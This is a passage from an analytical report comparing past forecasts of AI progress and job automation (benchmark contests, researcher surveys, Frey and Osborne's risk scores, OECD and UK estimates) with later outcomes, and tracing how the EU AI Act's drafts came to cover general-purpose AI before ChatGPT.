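The forecasts improved in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. He listed the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH score rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt acknowledged one oversight, that companies would also train larger models on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. Hypermind's entrants did well on MATH, but their forecasts were again far too low on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the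 record.

A participant in the Hypermind contest said they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months. People with access to the model didn't need to forecast its score, so a government could have learned more by asking OpenAI for a confidential briefing than by hiring the best forecasters. JASON, for example, had heard from only one company.

### What AI researchers expected

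In surveys, AI researchers have forecast much larger changes. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues got answers from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. Grace's team defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2061.

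The team repeated the survey in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the expected date among about 740 respondents was 2060. In late 2023, among 2,778 respondents, it was 2047. The date had barely changed in the six years to 2022, which included the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then it moved 13 years closer in little more than one year. Researchers could read about GPT-3 in 2020, but most seem to have changed their minds only after the release of a product that everyone could use.

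None of these dates has arrived, so the forecasts cannot yet be checked, but there are good reasons not to rely on them heavily. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should be no harder than doing every task. The answer was more than 120 years away in 2016 and still 2116 in the 2023 survey. Since the change of wording moved the forecasts by several decades, the respondents probably had no settled view.

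The 2016 survey also asked about smaller milestones, some of which can now be checked. Researchers expected a machine to write a high-school history essay that would earn a good grade in about 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

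The researchers' errors on these milestones are much like those of the Japanese experts, whose forecasts for language were also a few years too late. The similarity suggests that official panels had no trouble finding people who knew the field. Anyone who consulted a broad sample of researchers from the leading conferences in 2016 would also have got a forecast that was too slow, and a government had little reason to think it could do better.

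### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared them with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, over periods from two years to the end of the century.

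The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Both groups made these estimates before ChatGPT and a year before the Bletchley summit. A government that asked either group in 2022 would have heard that extinction from AI was unlikely, though 3% is a very high probability for an outcome that severe.

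The short-term questions tested both groups' accuracy. Steinhardt notes that in their first forecasts, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and some of them had evidently not heard of it. The AI experts did better, perhaps because more of them knew about Minerva.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the forecasts that had come due. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across all the subjects in the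 tournament, though, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on extinction, so the scores do not show who was right about the long-term danger. How fast people expect AI to improve need not determine how dangerous they think it is. But anyone who thought the danger was low because they expected AI to improve slowly now has a reason to raise their estimate.

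### The same mistake after ChatGPT

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after ChatGPT, though some by less than before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against about 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

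Over this period, an official who took chief executives' claims about their own products and delayed the predicted dates by up to a year would have done better than one who relied on superforecasters. This is awkward for governments, because officials have good reason to discount what chief executives say about the power of their own products.

The table lists some of Todd's examples beside the earlier forecasts. FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems. Todd made his forecasts for both in August 2025 as a member of LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute also runs.

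| What people forecast | Who, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind entrants, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind entrants, 2021 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
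| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss in the table comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%, partly from a belief that answering hard problems with known solutions was very different from having a new idea.

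Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second mistake was to assume that scores would rise in a straight line. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight-line forecast adds two points every half-year and reaches 10% after another eighteen months. But early progress on a benchmark is often closer to doubling, which gives 8%, 16% and then 32% over the same period. Scores have to level off as they approach 100%, but by then the straight-line forecast is already far too low. The entrants who saw 6.9% on MATH in 2021 and predicted 12.7% may have made a similar mistake.

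Todd chose which forecasts to review, including some of his own, so the sample is not neutral. Companies also work to beat benchmarks, which makes fast progress on them more likely than fast progress in general. The revenue figures are stronger evidence of fast progress, because customers had to pay. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of extremely fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Most forecasters underestimated the technology far more than its effects on the whole economy, and were right to expect no large effect on total output or employment by 2026.

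### Governments' own forecasting platforms

Governments had the means to collect forecasts like these long before ChatGPT. The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and wars, usually less than a year ahead, and Tetlock's team won by finding the most accurate people and putting them together. IARPA also funded SciCast, a public prediction market on science and technology, which closed in 2015, before anyone had built a large language model.

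Britain started Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 as an internal forecasting platform for officials. Within a year, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The questions that became public covered topics such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The rest are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked about language models before 2023.

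The American equivalent is more open. The Georgetown University centre that Jason Matheny had founded set up a site called Foretell in 2020, and its successor, INFER, moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the Defense Department. The public could take part in both. AI was one of their main subjects, but Foretell's early work concentrated on the politics and business around it. The centre's first study of the results, for example, was about relations between the Pentagon and technology companies. Such questions suit policymakers, who can act on a forecast about defence contracts more easily than on one about an exam score. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have published a record of how well its forecasters did on language models before 2023.

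That record would have been useful even if the forecasts were bad. Steinhardt could see in June 2022 that the forecasts had been wrong by nearly 38 percentage points, and a year later his forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were close to the actual results. JASON and the National Intelligence Council could not be scored this way, because neither had made a numerical forecast about general AI that could be checked by the following summer. Most of the numerical forecasts also predicted progress that was too slow, but the forecasters could find this out early enough for it to matter.

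## Estimates of jobs at risk from automation

Most of the job-risk figures that governments published between 2013 and 2022 go back to a single list of 70 occupations. Two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, drew it up in 2013 and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Later official estimates that started from the same list were 9%, 14% and 7.4%. Although the number of jobs judged to be at risk varied widely, the estimates were largely based on the same kinds of jobs being at risk, and this part was mostly wrong.

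### Seventy occupations

Since 2003 many labour economists had divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which don't. The economists who introduced this scheme counted driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as non-routine. By 2013 Google was testing driverless cars and software could read handwriting, so Frey and Osborne concluded that the boundary had moved. They thought that computers with enough data could take over almost any task that didn't require creativity, social intelligence or handling objects in untidy surroundings. They expected these three "bottlenecks" to remain for another decade or two.

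To quantify this, they met machine-learning researchers in Oxford and went through job descriptions from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, the group asked whether people could specify all the tasks well enough for the computer-controlled equipment of the day to do them, given enough data. They answered yes or no for the 70 occupations they felt surest about.

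Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). An algorithm learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings went with the yes or no answers. It gave each of 702 occupations a hidden score, *f*, and converted it into a probability:

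P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives about 88% and a score of −2 gives about 12%. The algorithm assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, so its results could contradict the labels it was trained on. For example, the group had marked waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm gave them 94% because their nine ratings resembled those of occupations the group had marked as automatable.

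When Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations, it predicted the labels of the other half well. This shows that the group had judged consistently, but not that they were right about computers, because the model contained no information about jobs that anyone had actually automated.

Finally, Frey and Osborne added up employment in every occupation with a probability of automation above 70%. The total was about 65 million jobs, or 47% of the 138 million in the data. They thought employers could automate these jobs perhaps within a decade or two, but said they were not trying to estimate how many would actually be lost.

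### The White House's 83%

President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used these scores in the 2016 *Economic Report of the President* to compare occupations at different wages (Oxford Martin School, 2016). According to a chart of the council's results on the National Academies website, the median probability of automation was 83% for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for those paying $20 to $40, and 4% for those paying more.

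Journalists soon misreported the first figure, a median probability, as a share of jobs. Nextgov's *Make Less Than $20 an Hour?* (2016) said that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour were likely candidates for automation. The two measures can differ. If five occupations of equal size had probabilities of 20%, 40%, 83%, 90% and 95%, the median would be 83%, but only three of the five, or 60%, would be above Frey and Osborne's threshold.

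On either reading, low-paid workers were most at risk. Another chart in the same slides, using OECD data, shows that 44% of workers who had not finished high school had highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree and none of those with a graduate degree. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans who lost out from AI. A policy based on these charts would have focused on cashiers and drivers and given little attention to graduates.

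### How 47% became 9%

The OECD commissioned its own estimate from three economists in Germany, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they argued against Frey and Osborne that employers usually automate tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave the job of bookkeeping clerk a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks did no group work and had no face-to-face contact. For shop salespeople the score was 92%, and only 4% worked without such contact.

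This objection is reasonable, but contact with customers protects jobs less than it seems to, because an online shop doesn't need a machine that can talk to shoppers in person.

Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The survey, whose reading and arithmetic questions the OECD also showed to computer scientists, asks people what they do at work. It placed each worker only in a broad occupational group, so the economists started by giving each American in the sample every Frey and Osborne score that might apply. They estimated how the scores varied with tasks, education, pay and other traits, then used those estimates to work out which score fitted each person best. They repeated these two steps until the estimates stabilized, then applied the formula to workers in other countries.

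"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) found that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The figure ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria and Germany.

This process added new information only about workers and kept the Oxford group's 2013 judgments about what computers could do.

The lower number may also be due more to the OECD's statistical model than to its focus on tasks, according to *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021), which the consulting firm PwC wrote for the British business department. PwC had reproduced both sets of results and found that the data on individual jobs explained little of the gap. Most of it came from the model's weak predictive power.

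As an extreme example, suppose that half of all jobs have a score of 95% and the other half 5%. A perfect model would put half of all jobs above the 70% threshold for high risk. A model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would predict the average, 50%, for every job and classify none as high-risk. The OECD model did better than that, but it still put most jobs in the middle.

Arntz and colleagues could argue that most jobs fall in the middle of the risk range because they mix tasks that are easy and hard to automate, and this is probably true of many jobs. But a less accurate model would have produced an even lower estimate, so the 9% figure is not a straightforward correction of the 47%.

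In the rest of their paper, the economists gave better reasons not to be alarmed, which hold whether the right figure is 9% or 47%. Firms adopt new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and cheaper production creates demand and therefore jobs.

Two years later, the OECD published another estimate, in Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*. The paper used finer occupational categories and kept closer to the original bottlenecks to automation. It estimated that about 14% of jobs in 32 countries, or more than 66 million, were at high risk, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

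Presenting *Automation, Skills Use and Training* at a conference in Brussels, Quintini (2019) said that fears of mass unemployment were probably exaggerated. Quintini also reported that risk fell steadily as pay and education rose, with no sign of an increase among the best-paid and most educated workers. Workers in fully automatable jobs got about a quarter as much job-related training as others. The obvious conclusion was to train low-skilled workers for the kinds of work that graduates did.

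### Britain's 7.4%, and an estimate with dates

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) applied the 2016 OECD method to England. In March 2019 it reported that 1.5 million people, or 7.4% of those it analysed, had jobs at high risk of automation, down from 8.1% in 2011 (ONS 2019). The skills survey covered only 8,892 people in the United Kingdom, so the ONS used it to estimate how risk varied with occupation, education, age and other traits, and then predicted the risk for about 20 million jobs.

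The figure fell from 8.1% because the mix of workers and jobs changed. The underlying scores dated from 2013 and never changed, so the decline does not mean that automation had become less of a threat. ONS also found that employment had grown between 2011 and 2017 in some of the 20 occupations with the highest scores.

Its method paper includes a comparison with private estimates. McKinsey's finding that fewer than 5% of occupations were at risk of full automation is weaker support for the OECD than it appears, because McKinsey counted only occupations in which machines could do everything. With the 70% threshold that the others used, McKinsey's model gave about 30%.

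PwC's study for the business department was the first of these official estimates to include a proper timetable. It estimated that about 7% of British jobs had a high probability of automation over five years, 18% over ten and just under 30% over twenty. At a new PwC workshop in July 2019, specialists reconsidered the original 70 occupations. A majority judged that 9% of them would be automatable within five years, 33% within ten and 53% within twenty. Frey and Osborne's group had judged 54% automatable, without giving a date. The totals almost match, but the two groups disagreed about which occupations were automatable, and this should have raised more doubt about the list than it did.

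| Estimate | Place | Jobs at high risk | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | United States | 47% | Perhaps a decade or two |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 21 OECD countries | 9% | None given |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | 32 OECD countries | 14% | None given |
| ONS, 2019 | England | 7.4% | None given |
| PwC, 2021 | United Kingdom | 7%, 18% and just under 30% | 5, 10 and 20 years |

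PwC's study, published in August 2021, explicitly assumed that AI would stay narrow for twenty years, an assumption the other studies left unstated. It called anything broader "very unlikely" in that time. OpenAI had described GPT-3 fifteen months earlier. PwC projected that managers and professionals would gain jobs, while clerical workers would lose them, followed later by drivers. It concluded that AI would probably widen the gap between high and low earners.

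The OECD returned to the subject on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022) reports that machines could now take over several high-level cognitive skills. But it still rates highly skilled occupations as less at risk, because they also need abilities that the researchers considered bottlenecks to automation.

### A lorry driver, a software developer and a writer

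In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated a 79% chance that the job of driving heavy lorries could be automated, compared with 4.2% for developing software applications and 3.8% for writers and authors. Driving seemed to need little originality or persuasion, and self-driving cars were already in development. Developers and writers scored low because their work needs a lot of originality.

Ten years later, in March 2023, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, a study of what language models could do for each occupation. They took about 19,000 tasks from O*NET and asked of each one whether a language model would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, without loss of quality. Some tasks passed with the model alone, and others would pass only if somebody built extra software around it. Their main measure of an occupation's exposure counts the second kind at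 half weight:

exposure = share of tasks exposed directly + ½ × share exposed with extra software

In an invented example, a job has 20 tasks, of which 8 are exposed directly and 6 with extra software. Its exposure is 8/20 + ½ × 6/20, or 55%. Human raters and GPT-4 both labelled the study's tasks, and they mostly agreed.

Based on the human raters' labels, writers and authors had an exposure of 82.5%, among the highest of any occupation. Programming and writing were the skills most closely associated with high exposure, so software developers also ranked near the top. A lorry driver can use a chatbot to plan a route or fill in a log, but the chatbot can't steer, couple a trailer or tie down a load, so most of the job counts as unexposed.

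The 79% is the chance that a machine could do the whole of the driver's job, while the 82.5% is a weighted share of tasks that a writer could do faster. Subtracting one from the other therefore makes no sense, but it is fair to compare how the three jobs rank in each set of estimates, and that ranking has reversed.

Findings on pay and education also changed. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rose with wages and was higher among people with degrees. In November 2023, Britain's Department for Education reached a similar result, ranking professional jobs in finance, law and management among the most exposed to AI, and roofers and plasterers among the least. Two years earlier, another department had published PwC's projection that AI would favour the educated. Both could be right, because a lawyer whose tasks are highly exposed may end up richer, but the earlier studies had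 treated a degree as a sign that machines couldn't do the work.

The reversal was partial. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, found in 2023 that clerical work was much more exposed to generative AI than any other broad group of occupations. Frey and Osborne had given general office clerks a 96% probability of automation, and that judgment has held up. They were wrong about the manual workers they thought replaceable and the creative professionals they thought safe.

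"The Future of Employment" may yet be right about lorries. Its time frame of "a decade or two" from 2013 runs until 2033, and the American company Aurora began commercial driverless runs in Texas in 2025. But nearly all lorries still had a driver in 2026, by which time AI had been writing passable articles and working code for years.

### The assumption that failed

Frey and Osborne asked their group whether people could specify a job's tasks well enough for a machine. This was a looser form of the old routine-task assumption. A programmer no longer had to write down every rule, but somebody still had to define success clearly enough to measure it. They therefore thought the main obstacle to machine creativity was stating what people value in creative work in a form a program could use. A machine that made subtle jokes, for example, would need knowledge as rich as a person's and some way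 to measure subtlety.

Language models got around this requirement. They learned the knowledge, and much of the taste, by predicting text that people had already written. Developers then asked people which of two answers they preferred and trained the models on the choices. This worked because someone who cannot define a good paragraph can usually still pick the better of two.

A second problem with the estimates is that O*NET rates how much of an ability a job demands of a person, but Frey and Osborne, and everyone who reused their scores, treated those ratings as a measure of how hard the job would be for a machine. Robots still struggle to lift irregular objects out of a cluttered box, which nearly every adult can do. For originality, the ratings err in the other direction and overstate its difficulty for machines. Employers pay for originality because it is scarce among people, so a model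 built on that rating will tend to classify well-paid work as safe.

Frey and Osborne named physical handling as a bottleneck, and repair and maintenance jobs came out at medium risk because of it. They also wrote that algorithms might eventually learn from large databases of code how to write programs to a person's specification, and that much of a software engineer's work might soon be open to automation. That is a good description of the coding tools that appeared eight years later. But their algorithm gave application developers a 4.2% probability of automation, and the official studies used the scores rather than the passage about code.

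### Unemployment and layoffs

Exposure to automation has led to few measurable job losses so far. American unemployment was about 3.6% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 4.0% in November 2026. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 that month. The labour market was weak by recent standards, but job losses were far smaller than a large part of 65 million.

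Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so this is roughly 0.3% of the total over the period. The count could be too high, because executives may prefer to blame AI for cuts that follow from weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out firms that stop replacing people who leave. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend.

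This counts against the many people who read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of unemployment. It does not refute Frey and Osborne, who did not forecast losses, or the OECD's economists, who warned readers not to treat jobs at risk as jobs lost. PwC's estimate is harder to test because the firm assumed that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced, so total employment could stay level whether its 7% was right or far off.

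### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. They adjusted for events that affected a whole firm at once. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

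The timing of the decline means other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the decline began before language models were very useful for professional programming. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which makes over-hiring less convincing as the full explanation. Still, payroll records can't show why a company decided not to hire someone.

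Other researchers found very little effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to government records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier computer technologies spread.

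These findings can be reconciled. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are such a small part of the workforce that they could have real trouble finding work without noticeably changing a national average. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long pieces of work by themselves, so the null results are good evidence about chatbots but rather weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

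Quintini expected young people to face the highest risk of any age group, and the ONS classed 15.7% of workers aged 20 to 24 as high-risk, compared with 1.3% of those aged 35 to 39. But Quintini was thinking of student jobs and entry-level positions, and the ONS thought most young people would move on to safer work as their careers developed. Both identified the right age group but the wrong jobs, since the young people in the Stanford data had mostly trained for skilled work with computers, as a decade of these reports had implied they should.

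### How quickly the gains arrive

AI makes people faster at particular tasks. Brynjolfsson and two other economists followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom got an assistant built on GPT-3. Those with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the least experienced of them resolved about a third more.

The productivity gain from AI shrinks as the measure moves closer to what customers receive. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). People still have to review the code, decide what to build and find users who want it.

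US output per hour rose by more than 2% in 2024, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI may have contributed a little, but productivity has grown that fast before for other reasons, and few firms had reorganised around AI by 2024.

The forecasters expected machines to take decades to manage creative and professional work, but it took less than one decade. However, readers who expected high automation scores to lead quickly to layoffs, as the British trends report did for 30% of banking jobs, were far too early. Arntz and colleagues' list of reasons for slow adoption has been a better guide to the years since 2022 than their 9% estimate.

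### Official employment projections

Governments could also use an alternative such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections, which cover every occupation. The bureau's economists project the size of the workforce, then the output of each industry, and then the mix of occupations each industry will employ. They adjust that mix where they see a technology spreading, but assume that technology will continue to change jobs at about its usual pace.

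In December 2013, three months after Frey and Osborne published their automation risk scores, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that total American employment would grow from 145.4 million in 2012 to 161.0 million in 2022. Actual employment in 2022 was 164.5 million, about 2% higher than projected, despite a pandemic that the projection had not included.

The bureau also did well on two of the three occupations above. It expected the number of heavy-lorry drivers to rise from 1.7 million to 1.9 million, and by 2022 there were about 2.2 million. It expected the number of software developers to rise from 1.0 million to 1.2 million, and there were about 1.6 million. It projected that the number of computer programmers, whom it counts separately, would grow by 8%, but the number fell by more than half, partly because employers and statisticians now call many of them developers.

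The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has kept its projection method since ChatGPT's release. In early 2025 it explained how its projections to 2033 accounted for AI. It expected the number of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4%, whereas Frey and Osborne had given the occupation a 98% chance of being automatable. It expected the number of software developers to grow by 17.9%. That growth could still happen, but payroll records so far show falling employment among developers in their early twenties.

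The bureau's record up to 2022 covers a decade when technology changed jobs at its usual pace. Its economists revise an occupation's share of an industry's jobs mainly when they see employers changing whom they hire. If AI agents replaced staff quickly, the projections would probably reflect it only after many of the jobs had gone.

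## Laws, strategies and export controls written before ChatGPT

A government loses more from a mistaken law, research budget or trade restriction than from a wrong employment projection, so these decisions can be better evidence of what officials expected. Before ChatGPT came out, the European Union was drafting a general law on AI, China was regulating machine-generated text, a few governments were helping to pay for language models, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

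### Sorting AI by its intended purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It took the Act's method from the EU's safety rules for products such as toys and medical devices, which mostly concern whether a product is fit for its purpose. European courts take fitness for purpose seriously, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) show in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* with the example of a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony. The pony was two centimetres too tall for the competitions its buyer had in mind, although its height would not have mattered to most buyers.

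The Commission proposed banning a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It would set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims. Chatbot providers and people who made deepfakes would have to tell the public that a machine was involved. All other AI would face no new requirements.

A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose. The proposal, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), defined this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider specified that use and its context in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

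OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020. An official trying to apply the proposal to it would have gone through these steps:

1. Is GPT-3 an AI system? Yes, because the definition covered machine-learning software that generates "content", among other outputs.
2. What is its intended purpose? OpenAI offered it for almost any task involving text, so there was no specific context.
3. Is it high-risk? No, because the provider had to intend it for one of the listed uses, or as a safety part of a regulated product.
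4. If an official treated it as high-risk anyway, what would OpenAI have to do? It would have to test the model for its intended purpose and make it accurate enough for that purpose. The proposal also defined foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose. Without a purpose, nobody could say what to test or what counted as misuse.
5. Who would be responsible if a small firm used GPT-3 to rank job applicants? Probably the small firm, which would have to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not change.

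The proposal's duty to label deepfakes covered images, audio and video but not text, so a company could publish an article written by GPT-3 without saying so.

In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission called both its definition of AI and its basic regulatory choices "future-proof". This was largely true of the definition, which fit the language models released later, but wrong about the regulatory choices. The Commission had given itself powers to update the list of AI techniques and add high-risk uses, so it expected new methods and new uses, but not a system that wasn't built for any particular use.

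### Was purpose a reasonable test?

There is a good case for regulating AI by its use. The same model can write birthday poems and help decide asylum claims, but only the second use needs close supervision. Rules based on use apply when someone builds an asylum tool, without restricting the poems.

Boine and Rolnick reply that some harms don't depend on a sensitive setting. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot invented. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Even systems with a clear purpose can pose this second problem, because the drug-discovery model had a clear purpose and the researchers reversed it.

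Boine and Rolnick blame the Commission's approach partly on timing. The Commission set out the approach in a White Paper in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3, and kept it in 2021. They also think lawmakers had in mind software like COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It was mostly a statistical formula with a handful of variables, and each of its scores served one kind of decision.

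Changes in the Commission's definition of AI support this explanation. In 2018 it described AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and take actions "with some degree of autonomy". By 2021 it described AI as software that generates outputs for objectives people set. The Commission had moved away from the idea of an autonomous agent shortly before companies began building agents from language models.

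### The exemption of November 2021

Some European policymakers had noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT came out, although Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed it afterwards. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, negotiates its own version of each proposed law under a presidency that rotates every six months. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021 and collected written comments from 18 countries.

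On 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, Slovenia circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft added an article on "general purpose AI systems", which perform widely useful functions such as recognising speech, answering questions and translating. It also included "generative AI systems" in the definition of AI and gave text, video and images as examples of their output.

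The Slovenian presidency saw that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose in the Commission's sense, so its early draft exempted them by name. Selling such a system would not trigger any of the law's duties, and anyone who adapted one for a regulated use would be responsible for it.

It is unclear whether Slovenia had language models in mind, because its list of functions could describe ordinary cloud services as easily as GPT-3. In November 2022 Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed out that the definitions under discussion also covered such services, including the object-detection models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented out.

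The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave a much clearer account from outside government in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). The paper named GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the Chinese model Wu Dao 2.0, and reported that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. It argued that hundreds of products might depend on one model, so a single flaw could affect them all. The institute wanted developers to share responsibility for safety with the companies using their models, because developers were best placed to assess the models and foresee misuse. It credited Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, with an early version of its proposed definition.

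Even the institute's idea of general-purpose AI was loose. Its examples included AlphaStar and MuZero, two DeepMind systems best known for playing games.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. Its draft covered general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes and gave their providers some of the high-risk duties, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reported that May. A recital in the French text (Council of the EU, 2022) described these as systems that their providers intend to perform general functions in many contexts, so the definition still depended on the provider's intention.

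The Czech presidency's September draft put general-purpose AI under a separate title (Council of the EU, 2022). On 24 November, six days before ChatGPT's release, Mozilla wrote that discussion of general-purpose AI tended to focus on models such as GPT-3, PaLM and the image generator DALL·E 2.

The member governments adopted their common position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act on how to apply them. The governments had agreed to include such systems in the law but had put off deciding what their developers must do. The September draft shows that this approach was not a reaction to ChatGPT.

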